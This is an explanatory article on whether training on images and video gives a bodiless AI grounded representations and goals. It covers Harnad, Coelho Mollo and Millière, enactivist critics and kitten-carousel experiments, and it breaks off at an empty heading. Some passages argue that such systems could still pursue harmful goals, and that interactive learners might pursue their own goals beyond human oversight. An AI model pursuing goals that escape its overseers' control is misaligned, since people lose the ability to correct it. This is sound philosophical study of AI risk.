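# Can images and video ground an AI system that never acts?

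## What do embodiment critics say an AI without a body lacks?

Critics who stress embodiment, the role of a living, moving body in thought, hold that an AI system without a body lacks grounding. In cognitive science and AI research, grounding is whatever connects a system's internal states or words to the things they are about, without help from an outside interpreter. A person's thought about a cup is about the cup even if nobody else ever learns of it, whereas the word "cup" on a shopping list depends on a reader for its meaning. These critics hold that all of a bodiless system's words and internal states depend on an interpreter in the same way. Some of them conclude that such a system cannot have goals about the physical world, and that fears of AI systems with dangerous aims of their own are therefore misplaced.

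The perceptual reply to these critics starts with models that learn from images and video. Such a model may never have moved a cup, but light from real cups reached the cameras whose recordings shaped it. There is still dispute over whether this kind of contact is enough for a model to represent physical objects, and then to have goals about them. In the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' public debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning argued the yes side, and David Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan argued the no side.

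### The symbol grounding problem

The modern discussion goes back to a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of tokens that stand for Chinese characters, and a book of rules for which tokens to pass out when others come in. To a Chinese speaker outside, the exchange is a perfect conversation, but the person in the room doesn't understand a word of it. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this thought experiment to develop what he named the symbol grounding problem. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes his question of how the interpretation of a formal symbol system can be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

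Harnad's illustration is a system that knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of shapes it looks up leads only to other strings of shapes. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe this as a merry-go-round, because however long the search lasts, it never leads from a shape to a tree or a cup.

A dictionary is useless only to a learner who knows no words at all. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which asks how many words a learner must already know, points out that the regress from one definition to the next ends once enough of the defining words have meaning from some other source. Someone who already knows "boat", "under" and "water" can learn "submarine" from its entry. The paper locates that other source "almost certainly in the sensorimotor capacity to pick out their referents",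 which for "boat" means being able to find boats.

Early AI programs fit Harnad's diagnosis well. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, moved virtual blocks in response to typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block", and Winograd had specified in its code what "red" and "block" corresponded to. Harnad wanted two kinds of sensory representation to support the symbols. Iconic representations transform the shapes that objects project onto a sensory surface but preserve them in that new form. Categorical representations capture the features that stay constant from cup to cup and so help distinguish cups from bowls. He expected neural networks to supply both.

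That proposal doesn't obviously require arms or legs, and a camera attached to a neural network seems to satisfy it. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts Searle's reply that cameras and microphones would bring the Chinese room "just more Chinese". The camera's signal arrives as another stream of tokens, and the person inside cannot tell that it came from a cup. This early objection is weaker than it looks, because Searle was asking whether the system understands, while Harnad, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe, was asking whether its symbols mean anything. A state inside the room could depend on cups and carry information about them even if nobody in the room knew.

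Large language models compute over vectors (long lists of numbers) where SHRDLU used symbols. A model turns each word or word fragment into a vector and predicts the next one, and training adjusts its parameters to better match the actual text. Replacing symbols with numbers does not remove the difficulty. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated it in 2020 with a superintelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. They expected the octopus, which has never encountered a coconut, to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop that expectation because language models often answer such questions plausibly. They argue that even if the octopus never made a mistake, we would still need to explain what makes its signals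 about coconuts. They call this the vector grounding problem.

### Five relations that share a name

Part of the confusion comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use for five different relations by Coelho Mollo and Millière's count. Referential grounding connects a word or an internal state to what it refers to in the world; the name "Paris" and a map of Paris both pick out the same city. Sensorimotor grounding connects a word or concept to sensory and motor states within the same system, as when the concept of football draws on the movement of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a struck ball. In relational grounding, a word gets its meaning from other words, as "bachelor" does from "unmarried" and "male". Communicative grounding happens in conversation, when one speaker asks another to rephrase a garbled remark until both understand "the dog" the same way. Epistemic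 grounding links words to stored facts. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, compared a patient's symptoms with stored medical rules.

On their analysis, only referential grounding connects words to the things they are about. MYCIN's rules can't give symbols meaning unless the rules already have meaning. Speakers who settle on a common use of "dog" rely on concepts that each of them already had. Words that define one another can form indefinitely many coherent networks, and nothing inside a network determines which one fits the actual world. Sensorimotor grounding has a similar gap, which matters for the embodiment critics. It ties the concept of football to a visual state but doesn't explain what makes that visual state about footballs. If the explanation is that the visual state resembles a football, then the connection to footballs comes from the resemblance rather than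 from the tie between the concept and the visual state.

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, treat grounding as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. For a system told to pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl, they ask whether its interpretation matches what the speaker meant, and whether the states behind that match arose because they led to success at such tasks. They also ask whether the interpretation survives a typo or a change in the lighting, and whether a system that has learned "left of" and "behind" separately can handle a new arrangement. Their claim about language models is milder than the embodiment critics' and easier to test. They judge that language models show a fair match on linguistic tasks but lack any history of selection for success on tasks in the world, unless they interact with it.

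### Training on images and video

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images or video together with text. A common training task is to predict whether an image and a caption belong together, which teaches the network to produce similar vectors for a picture of a dog and the words "a dog". The network can then caption new pictures or answer questions about them. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, present such models as a potential answer to the complaint that text-only models cannot tie their words to the world. A video-trained model learns by predicting missing or future parts of a clip, and the training procedure adjusts the network according to the error.

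Training is passive when the system learns from recorded data without choosing actions or receiving their consequences. A model trained on video still gets feedback, because each prediction is corrected, but its predictions don't affect the video. If a recorded ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out on the far side, it does so whatever the model predicts. An infant playing with a ball, by contrast, chooses where to push it and then sees the result.

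Adding records of movement to the data does not make the training active, as a thought experiment by Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrates. They imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything its wearer senses and every movement the wearer makes, from birth. Scientists fit millions of people with it, cut the recordings into pieces of perhaps five seconds, and train a network to predict each piece from the ones before. The network's vectors for "football" would be richly connected to the sight of balls and to the motor commands for kicking. The network would have ample sensorimotor grounding, but it would never have kicked anything itself, because other people made all the kicks in its data. Existing systems such as Gato, a 2022 model that learned from robot joint torques and button presses as well as text and images, go a small way in this direction.

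Coelho Mollo and Millière see text, captioned images and sensorigraph recordings as points on a continuum, with sensorigraph recordings containing the most information about the structure of the world. If they are right, moving from text to video gives a system more information but doesn't change its relation to the world. An embodiment critic can accept this and reply that their objection was always to that relation.

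### The argument against AI risk

In numbered steps, the argument from embodiment to a conclusion about risk runs as follows.

1. A system can have dangerous goals about the physical world only if it has grounded representations of that world.
2. A system can have grounded representations of the physical world only if it has taken part in a sensorimotor loop, in which its movements change what it senses and what it senses guides its next movements.
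3. A disembodied AI system has taken part in no such loop.
4. So a disembodied AI system has no dangerous goals about the physical world.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with at least one of them.

Premise 1 depends on the content of a goal, which is the state of affairs that would fulfill it. A goal to drain a reservoir has to be about the reservoir. A program whose states concern only positions on a virtual chessboard may pursue checkmate relentlessly without having any goal that involves water.

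The critics support premise 2 by appealing to how people understand words. The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* ties meaning to human abilities to act, perceive and feel. In its example, people's understanding of a paper sandwich wrapper includes its feel, its weight, and that they can scrunch it up for a game of hoops. Enactivism backs the premise with a theory of perception as something the perceiver does. It is a family of views on which perception and thought consist in, or depend on, an organism's active engagement with its surroundings.

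The argument works only if "grounded" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2. If it means sensorimotor grounding, the sensorigraph network is a counterexample to premise 2, since it has abundant links to sensory and motor states but has never been in a loop. Premise 1 also becomes less plausible, because it is hard to see why a goal about a reservoir should require motor imagery. If "grounded" means referential grounding, premise 1 is plausible, but premise 2 becomes a strong claim about what reference requires. The critics need this second meaning, so their argument depends mainly on premise 2.

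### Who makes the argument

The four steps combine arguments from different critics. The critics whose views are closest to these steps disagree about what an AI system is missing, and some draw no conclusion about risk.

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) calls embodiment a generalized variant of the symbol grounding problem, but he thinks it requires more than sensors and limbs. In his account, a living cell makes the enzymes and membranes that keep it going, and its primary goal, to stay alive, arises from this self-manufacture. A bacterium therefore swims toward food without anyone giving it that aim. An algorithm, by contrast, gets its target from people and runs on hardware it did not make. Jaeger argues that a robot body would not help, because people must also supply the sensors, motors and interfaces. He infers that an unaligned general AI running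 free is "an extremely unlikely scenario at this point", and would rather people worried about what narrow AI does to human behavior.

The inference has a gap in its use of the word "goal". Jaeger accepts that algorithms have purposes imposed by people and can have some freedom to choose among tasks. A system can do damage while pursuing a purpose in the physical world, even if people supplied that purpose. He also describes a self-driving car's software as a model of traffic, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the correlations an algorithm finds have no real meaning beyond its own closed domain.

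Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion without appealing to a sensorimotor loop. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that AI on a par with human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, a complex dynamic system, and that no mathematical model could make such a system run on a computer. They keep this core argument in the second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025). In an interview with Dormehl (2022), *Why AI will never rule the world*, Smith said that a machine that cannot have a will cannot have an evil will, so there is nothing to fear except what people do with machines, as with guns. But the worry about dangerous goals does not depend on malice, because a system could cause harm while pursuing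 a harmless-sounding target.

Alva Noë, a philosopher and leading enactivist, comes closest to denying that AI systems have goals of any kind. In *Rage against the machine*, he describes human beings as creatures of disturbance. Something always irritates or disorients them, and without irritation they would have no goals, no tasks and no world to care about. Computers, he argues, make moves in games that people invented and have no concerns of their own. In a 2014 public radio commentary, *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence* (NHPR), he said one reason not to worry about machines smarter than people was that nobody had yet made a machine that was smart at all. That conclusion concerns one sort of risk, and he did not base it on a claim about grounding. In the later essay, he grants that AI brings dangers but treats it as a tool in human hands.

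In *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (2023), the cognitive scientist and philosopher Anthony Chemero calls for a science of cognition that focuses on humans as embodied, social animals. In the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), he says that language models do not know what their words mean and "don't give a damn", whereas people care about the world because they are committed to their own survival. His claim is about how AI differs from human intelligence, not whether AI is dangerous.

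### Where the perceptual reply applies

The perceptual reply challenges premise 2, the claim that grounded representation requires a loop. If a model's internal state can pick out cups because cups shaped it through cameras and recordings, then a system can represent physical objects without having acted on any, and step 4 no longer follows. The use of a camera is not enough to show that the state picks out cups. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, which depends instead on the right history of learning.

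The same post is also relevant to premise 3. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer "vision language action" models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on images, language, bodily states and action trajectories. Critics cannot extend the argument to these systems by citing the lack of a body. Jaeger could still object that the robot did not make itself, but that objection does not concern sensorimotor loops.

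One reason to call the perceptual reply partial is that even if it fully refuted premise 2, it would leave premise 1 intact. Premise 1 makes grounded representation necessary for a dangerous goal, but not sufficient. A map represents a city without having any goal, and a model might likewise represent reservoirs perfectly well without having a goal about any of them. Critics can therefore abandon premise 2 and argue that goals need some further ingredient. Jaeger's candidate is self-manufacture, Noë's is irritation, and Chemero's is a stake in one's own survival. More video would not obviously supply any of these.

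## Why do enactivists hold that perceiving requires acting?

The argument that disembodied AI has no dangerous goals depends mainly on its second premise, that only a system with a sensorimotor loop can represent the physical world. Enactivists supply most of the support for that premise, but they differ on what is required. Some hold that a perceiver must know, in practice, how its movements would change what it senses. Others hold that things have meaning only for a living being that can fail to keep itself alive. A related group of researchers holds that the brain predicts its own sensations and must act to test those predictions. A model trained on video could nearly meet one of these requirements and completely fail another.

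Enactivists all oppose what the philosopher Susan Hurley named the input-output picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* explains that, on this picture, movement matters only as a means of changing the input, and perception depends directly on the input alone. Enactivists claim instead that perception depends on action constitutively, meaning that a capacity for movement is part of what perceiving is. Noë's *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006) illustrates the input-output picture with a photographer, who has to carry a camera around to get a photograph, although the photograph's qualities don't depend on how the camera got there. If the input-output picture is right, a network that receives the camera's images loses nothing when someone else moves the camera.

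### Knowing how the view would change

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, describe seeing as a way of exploring the world that depends on knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensory input changes when the perceiver or the object moves. They imagine engineers steering a remote-controlled vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster mixes up the connections in the control cable. The screens and dials stop making sense, and the levers do the wrong things. The engineers can press buttons and watch what changes to work out which lights belong to the vessel's outside sensors and which to its robot arms.

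They argue that the brain is in a similar position. The rules that connect movement to input mark a nerve impulse as visual, since nothing in the impulse itself does. When the body moves forward, the image on the retina expands, and during a blink it goes blank. A blink does nothing to a sound, but turning the head changes the delay between the sound reaching one ear and the other.

Objects add further rules about how their appearance changes as the viewer moves, and a plate on a table shows how grasping these rules could amount to seeing a shape. From a fair distance, along a line of sight 30 degrees above the tabletop, a round plate projects an ellipse half as tall as it is wide. An oval plate with those proportions, propped up to face the viewer squarely, projects the same ellipse, so the viewer cannot tell from the outline alone which plate is there. If the viewer stands up and the line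 of sight rises to 45 degrees, the round plate's outline becomes about 0.71 times as tall as it is wide, while the propped oval's flattens slightly, to about 0.48. On this theory, a person who is ready for the outline to become rounder as they stand sees the plate as round even while its image is an ellipse.

O'Regan and Noë identify the visual quality of a shape with the set of all the distortions it would undergo if it or the viewer moved. The set is infinite, but the brain can extract laws from it. People with normal sight have learned these laws so thoroughly that they no longer notice them. A patient who was born blind with cataracts and later gained sight was surprised by how much a round coin changed shape when it turned.

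Some of these laws hold whatever code the nervous system uses. Suppose an eye moves along a very long straight line. Every receptor that was on the line's image stays on it, so the stimulation doesn't change. Scrambling the optic nerve would alter the pattern of signals, but the pattern would still stay constant as the eye moved. This gives O'Regan and Noë an answer to Searle's complaint that a camera would bring the Chinese room "just more Chinese". A perceiver that can move could learn something about lines from signals in a code nobody had explained to it.

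The theory allows a perceiver to see while keeping still, provided it is ready for the changes that various movements would bring. O'Regan and Degenaar say this outright in *What is the brain doing in the sensorimotor theory?*, comparing the perceiver to a jeweller who keeps still while soldering a ring. The 2001 paper can seem to require movement, because it says that the animal must be exploring and must exercise its mastery now, but it is contrasting this with knowledge that lies idle. A missile guidance system, for example, may store programs for tracking many kinds of plane but use only the one that fits the plane ahead. Noë answers the objection that paralysis is not blindness in much the same way as O'Regan and Degenaar, since paralyzed people still understand how movement would alter what they see. He adds that images held fixed on the retina fade, so eyes need some movement to keep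 working. This fading is specific to eyes, and an ordinary camera on a tripod does not have the problem.

It is less certain that the theory requires a perceiver to have moved in the past. Noë says that a perceiver can test and learn the patterns only by moving itself, and he cites an experiment in which two kittens received the same visual stimulation but only the one that walked developed normal depth perception. That claim is about how animals acquire the knowledge, whereas his central claim is that having this knowledge is part of perceiving. Someone could accept the central claim and still doubt that self-movement is the only way to get the knowledge. The theory therefore requires only practical knowledge that is ready for use.

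Noë cites experiments with distorting lenses as evidence that stimulation without this knowledge is not enough. One subject, K, wore prism glasses that delivered sharp, fully informative light to his eyes but changed how the image shifted when he moved his head. Walls slanted, a truck bent as he followed it with his eyes, and the road arched like a wave. Noë calls this experiential blindness, a partial failure to see despite normal stimulation. He considers it stronger evidence than the confusion of newly treated cataract patients, because their visual sensations may be abnormal. K lost a stable sense of where things were and what shape they had, but he could still recognize trucks and trees. If recognizing a truck involves a state that picks out trucks, that state survived the disruption, although K already had a lifetime of ordinary seeing behind him.

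A model trained only on images is given the outlines of objects but not the way those outlines change as a viewer moves. If its data include thousands of plates photographed from different heights, it can learn that plates appear as ellipses of many proportions. No single photograph shows how a plate's outline would change if the viewer stood up, though a model might infer some of this from many pictures of the same scene.

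O'Regan and Noë think a perceiver has to master how sensory input changes when either the perceiver or the object moves. Video shows part of this. Footage of a waiter turning a plate, for example, shows how the plate's appearance changes as it turns. But video doesn't record whose movement caused a change. When a plate drifts across the frame, either the table slid or the camera turned, and the model has to work out which from the background. Recorded motor signals supply the missing information about the perceiver's own movements. With a long and varied record of these signals alongside the video, a model could learn which movements cause which changes without acting itself.

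O'Regan and Noë could reply that this discovery is not yet mastery. They mean practical rather than propositional knowledge, the kind that lets people notice that new glasses have changed the usual visual distortions, even though they could never list those distortions. They also say that mastery makes sense only in relation to a system's behavior and purpose, and a network that only predicts frames has little behavior. Yet if engineers connected such a network to a movable camera and it tracked objects correctly from the start, it would be hard to argue that it had lacked the knowledge before it was connected. O'Regan and Noë also do not reserve mastery for living things. They write that a working missile guidance system "knows all about" the contingencies of tracking a plane, though they put the phrase in scare quotes, and they allow that a machine could have visual awareness if it also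 used its mastery in thought and planning.

The theory therefore supports premise 2 less than its slogans suggest. It requires a perceiver to know how a sensorimotor loop works, but doesn't rule out a system that learned this from other people's movements. It is also a theory of perceptual experience, and an AI system might represent plates without experiencing anything.

Noë thinks stimulation without sensorimotor knowledge has no content at all. He imagines a person who is deaf and blind and has lost all sense of position and movement, but can still feel things on the skin. Someone presses a warm spoon against this person's thigh. Noë suspects that the person would feel warmth but would not perceive a warm object at any particular place. This is a plausible description of the experience, but it doesn't show that the sensation carries no information about the spoon, and defenders of the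 perceptual reply would start from there.

### Meaning for something that can fail

Enactivists who start from biology would say that the missile has no understanding of planes. This branch of enactivism descends from Francisco Varela, and its later authors include Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) sets out its reasoning, starting, as Jaeger does, from a living cell's self-manufacture, or autopoiesis. The cell's processes form a network in which each one enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. The network is precarious, because the processes would break down if they stopped supporting each other. The cell therefore has to keep producing itself to stay alive.

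This gives the cell a standard of success that does not depend on any observer's opinion. Some exchanges with its surroundings help it to continue and others threaten it. The cell also needs what Di Paolo calls adaptivity, the ability to regulate its dealings with the environment to avoid conditions that would kill it. Jaeger's bacterium has both, and it swims toward food and away from compounds that block its metabolism. On this account, the chemicals mean something to the bacterium because its survival depends on them.

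Kiverstein and colleagues distinguish meaning in this sense from information, which they define as a statistical correlation between the states of two systems. They consider it uncontroversial that correlation alone does not make a system's states meaningful for that system. For example, a thermometer's reading tracks the temperature of a room, but the temperature doesn't matter to the thermometer.

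If these enactivists are right, the choice of training data hardly matters for grounding. Images give a network correlations with the look of objects, video adds correlations across time, and motor signals add correlations with movement. None of these gives the network anything to lose, since the computer keeps running as before after a bad prediction. Developers do delete models that predict badly, but a model does nothing during training to detect or avert its deletion, whereas a bacterium swims away from poison.

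In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) divide the complaint into two questions, whether a system can evaluate its own behavior as it happens and whether the standard it uses is its own. They argue that ordinary supervised learning, in which people provide the correct answers, meets neither condition. A model trained on video needs no human labels, but people still chose its task, and the training procedure still evaluates its outputs.

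Di Paolo proposed a less strict version of the biological demand in 2003. Because engineers have found it difficult to build machines that physically produce themselves, he proposed that they aim for self-sustaining patterns of behavior instead. Kiverstein and colleagues call the result sensorimotor autonomy, and suggest that such patterns could ground values and goals much as metabolism does. A robot might in principle qualify, but a network that only completes recorded clips would not, because it has no patterns of interaction to sustain. The conclusion of *The Problem of Meaning* includes the objection that a program could model sensorimotor autonomy without being autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence, and that real autonomy may require a material body.

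The biological account works better as an account of goals than of reference. Kiverstein and colleagues use "meaning" and "relevance" interchangeably, so for them a cup has meaning for a system only if the cup matters to it. But referential grounding concerns what an internal state picks out, and people can think about things that make no difference to them, such as a pebble on a distant beach. A defender can say that only a creature with some concerns could have such idle thoughts, but that takes a further argument. Whether a system can have goals without an organism's needs is a separate dispute.

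### Predicting the results of one's own actions

In *Generating meaning*, a 2024 paper on "passive AI", Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues note that, on a prominent theory in neuroscience, brains and generative AI both use generative models, which predict incoming data. They argue that an organism's model differs because it must predict and control what the organism's own actions will lead it to sense. Acting tests the model again and again, and they consider this essential to genuine understanding. The paper's highlights, reprinted in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), add that purposeful interaction gives organisms a "sense of mattering". The highlights also suggest that future AI might learn affordances, the possibilities for action that its surroundings offer, before passive training or in place of it.

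Active inference, the theory behind this, treats perception, action and learning as ways of reducing the gap between what an organism predicts and what it senses. A person who expects a cup to be within reach and finds it isn't can either revise the expectation or move closer, while a passively trained network can only revise its predictions.

*A tale of two densities* has the subtitle "active inference is enactive inference", but Kiverstein and colleagues report that researchers disagree on how active inference and enactivism fit together, and that several critics consider them incompatible. One difficulty is that the mathematics of active inference also applies to swinging pendulums. Kiverstein and colleagues respond by distinguishing pendulums from systems that select actions based on their expected results.

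A model trained on images learns nothing directly about how one event follows another. A model trained on video does learn how scenes tend to develop, but it gets no information about which changes resulted from an action and which would have happened anyway. Organisms have a fairly simple mechanism for this called corollary discharge, in which signals from the motor system help the brain tell the effects of its own movements from outside events. Video with recorded motor signals provides pairs of actions and results, the form of data a model of action needs. As with the sensorigraph, though, the actions are someone else's, and the network cannot try any that the recording lacks.

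Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, are more open to passive training than the earlier abstract suggests. They say that models trained on bodily signals as well as sights and sounds might develop a more grounded understanding of concepts such as force and temperature than models trained on language alone. They also take seriously the possibility that agency in learning may be unnecessary if the data is large and diverse enough, because the recordings would already contain every relevant regularity. Systems might then form effective internal representations however the data was collected.

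A system that learns only from human data may never get beyond what people already know, and one that cannot experiment may miss causes that the data does not reveal. A system trained away from the noise of the real world may also be unable to cope there. These are serious worries about how much such a system could learn, but they do little to show that its states are not about physical objects at all. A student who learns only from books may have a limited grasp of chemistry and still have beliefs about acids.

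They describe systems that learn by acting on their surroundings, as an alternative to scaling up passive training. Such a system doesn't strictly need a body. In one of their examples, a digital sports coach learns from players' performance which advice works. They also propose that systems learn alongside people, as children do. They point out that even a child who seems to be passively watching a teacher is learning in a social setting and has its own goals.

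They write that if the interactive option succeeds, the resulting systems could pursue their own goals, and people would have fewer opportunities to oversee what the systems learn. This should worry anyone who takes comfort in the lack of a sensorimotor loop, because adding the loop that critics say is missing could create the danger that its absence was supposed to rule out.

### Recent criticism of multimodal models

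Rafiee and Sutton, who draw on enactivism without confining themselves to it, make the most direct recent criticism from an enactive standpoint. They dispute that video-generation systems acquire an understanding of intuitive physics by observation alone. In an example they take from Goddu and colleagues (2024), a system learns the regularities of traffic lights from observation. It may accurately predict the order of green, yellow and red, but if the light breaks, or someone needs to stop the traffic, it has no other knowledge to draw on. They say an enactive system can intervene and explore when its expectations fail.

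The example is persuasive if a model's data contains only working lights. Real video collections probably include broken lights, police officers directing cars and pedestrians pressing buttons, and a model could learn from those what people do when the pattern breaks. Rafiee and Sutton insist that the difference is one of kind, not accuracy, so more footage would not satisfy them. Whether they are right depends on what observation can establish about the effects of an intervention, a question with its own formal theory.

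They do not conclude that AI needs a living body. They see a partial remedy in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Such a system gathers its own data and learns what its actions lead to. They say this structurally resembles enactive ideas but is not equivalent to them, because important elements, such as standards of success that the system generates itself, remain weak or absent.

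In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the vision-language-action models that control robots are still largely passive by their definition, even though these models already include actions. People select and curate most of the training data, and any period of independent practice is usually far shorter. They also object to the order in which such systems learn. Many start from a language model and attach vision and movement to it, whereas a child first learns how the world works by interacting with it and then attaches words to what it knows. A child asked to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile can draw on what it already knows about reaching, gripping and breaking things.

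A robot that learns in an unusual order may well be clumsy, but its states could still be connected to cups. Some of the paper's own evidence also complicates the claim that organisms get their models from interaction. Grid cells, which help an animal keep track of its position, can show their characteristic activity before the animal has any experience of navigating. In the nematode worm *C. elegans*, researchers recorded 109 neurons while holding the animal still, and the activity passed through distinct states that matched seven kinds of movement, such as crawling forward and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret such findings as evidence of built-in dynamics that action later aligns with the world. On that reading, evolution supplies part of the model, and an individual's own actions contribute less than the contrast with passive AI suggests.

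### Minds without content

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject the terms in which both sides usually argue, holding that basic minds have no content. A state has content, in their sense, if it presents things as being a certain way and so can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. The belief that a cup is full has content because it would be false if the cup were empty. The rings of a tree vary with its age, but they have no content because they don't present the tree as being any particular age and so can't be inaccurate.

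Kiverstein and colleagues cite Hutto and Myin for the point that correlation is not meaning, but Hutto and Myin draw a more radical conclusion from it. They argue that nobody has explained how correlation could become content in a creature without language, and that basic perceiving and acting do not need content. On their view, a cat stalking a bird responds to it in ways shaped by a history of such encounters, without representing the bird as being any particular way. Content comes later, with shared practices such as language, in which people can hold one another to standards of correctness. Noë, by contrast, still describes perceptual experience as having representational content and thinks the brain very likely contains internal representations.

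On Hutto and Myin's view, a network trained on images alone has no content, and adding video or motor signals would not give it any. They hold that the cat's perception has no content either, so a lack of content cannot distinguish AI systems from animals. An embodiment critic who accepts their view would have to point instead to the cat's history of dealing with birds. Vision-language models are a harder case because the captions they are trained on come from people who use words under shared standards. Hutto and Myin could ask whether such a model takes part in that practice or has only learned from what those people wrote.

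Hutto and Myin's position also challenges premise 1, the claim that dangerous goals require grounded representations. If they are right about cats, a cat can kill a bird without representing it. An AI system might likewise direct its behavior at something in the physical world without any contentful state. In that case, showing that the system had no grounded representations would not prove that it was safe.

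## What happens to animals and people who see but cannot act?

Researchers can test enactivist claims on animals and people who see but have little chance to act. Noë's example of the two kittens comes from the most famous of these tests, which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, and its movement pulled the other around through a mechanical linkage, so the two received equivalent visual stimulation. The carried kitten could still move its legs, but this did not affect where it went. In this respect it resembled a model trained on video, whose view of the world depends on someone else's movements.

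Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over a shallow drop on one side and a deep drop on the other. The walking kittens distinguished the two sides, but the carried kittens showed no sign of doing so and also failed to guide their paws by sight. Held and Hein concluded that self-generated movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz draws a weaker conclusion in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* (2006). He points out that the carried kittens walked around and responded to objects once they were free, though clumsily, and that they recovered quickly. A kitten that has never steered its paws by sight may see perfectly well but not know which movement goes with which sight. It would also have had little chance to learn what a drop means for its body. The visual cliff can't rule this out because it measures only where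 an animal steps.

A follow-up that Hein and colleagues published in 1970 counts against part of this explanation. They let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other. General timidity can't explain the failures, since the same kittens passed when they used the first eye. And if a kitten saw depth equally well with both eyes, whatever it had learned about drops through one should have helped it with the other. The results fit better with Prinz's suggestion that links between sight and movement were missing, because such links might form separately for each eye.

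Hein and colleagues also let some kittens walk after a period of riding. These kittens needed more hours than others to learn to stretch out their forelegs toward an approaching surface, so riding in the carousel seems to have done some harm beyond depriving them of practice. A kitten may learn to ignore its own steps if they never change what it sees.

### Walking, looking around and paying attention

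Other laboratories had difficulty repeating the carousel result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues tested the idea that the carried kittens had simply paid less attention to their surroundings. Some kittens that could not walk around watched toy cars race on a track. Others rode in a go-cart that moved when they lifted their heads and closed a switch. The kittens with something to hold their attention distinguished depth on the visual cliff, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing of interest did not.

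Walk and colleagues credited the learning to attention rather than self-movement. But the kittens that watched the cars often turned their heads. Turning the head changes the view in the regular ways that O'Regan and Noë describe, so an enactivist can say that these kittens were exploring. The experiment is good evidence that kittens can learn about depth without walking, but it does not show whether they can do so without acting at all.

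In 1958 Held and Hein asked adults to mark where the corners of a square appeared to be, before and after they watched one of their hands through a prism that shifted everything to one side. People learned to correct for the shift if they moved the hand themselves, but not if an experimenter moved it or if it stayed still. In later experiments, people who walked around wearing prisms adapted, but people who rode in a wheelchair did not, even when they controlled the wheelchair themselves. This suggests that control over one's own movement is not enough. Held concluded that the feedback has to match the behavior that is adapting, so people have to walk to correct their walking.

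Several laboratories then found that passive movement worked just as well, and a few reported adaptation with no movement at all. One explanation is that people notice a mismatch between where they see a hand and where they feel it, whoever moves it. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that self-generated movement helps people adapt but isn't essential. Prinz doubts that adaptation changes vision. He compares it to combing your hair in a mirror, where you learn to move your arm to the right place although the reflection still appears to be in front of you.

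Movement does affect what adults see in at least some cases. In 2003 Mark Wexler showed people moving patterns that could be seen as more than one arrangement in depth. The same pattern looked different depending on whether the viewers moved their own heads or an experimenter moved them, and he traced the difference to the details of the motor command. The brain seems to use its motor commands to help interpret what it sees.

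### Touch at a distance

Paul Bach-y-Rita's sensory substitution apparatus turns the picture from a video camera into a pattern of electrical pulses on the skin of the torso or the tongue. In the version Prinz describes, the cameras sit on glasses. With training, blind users could identify the shapes of objects around them, avoid obstacles and tell when one object partly hid another. Enactivists focus most on reports that users who controlled the camera came to perceive objects in front of them instead of tingling on the skin. They infer that these users had learned how their own movements changed the pulses.

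Prinz agrees that users learn new responses to the pulses, but he doubts that they experience anything visual. People can use touch to perceive things they are not touching directly. Someone who taps an object with a cane can feel its shape, and a driver can feel the surface of the road. Similarly, a smoke alarm alerts people to smoke without making them smell it.

This is a good objection to Noë's account of what makes an experience visual, but it need not undermine a claim about reference. A blind user's tactile states may pick out a chair across the room whether or not the chair looks like anything to the user. The device also gives the perceptual reply some support, because people came to perceive distant objects from camera signals delivered through touch, which had never carried such signals before. However, the users learned to interpret the signals while moving around, and they had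 dealt with physical objects all their lives. Their success does not show what the signals could do for a system with neither advantage.

### Children who have never crawled

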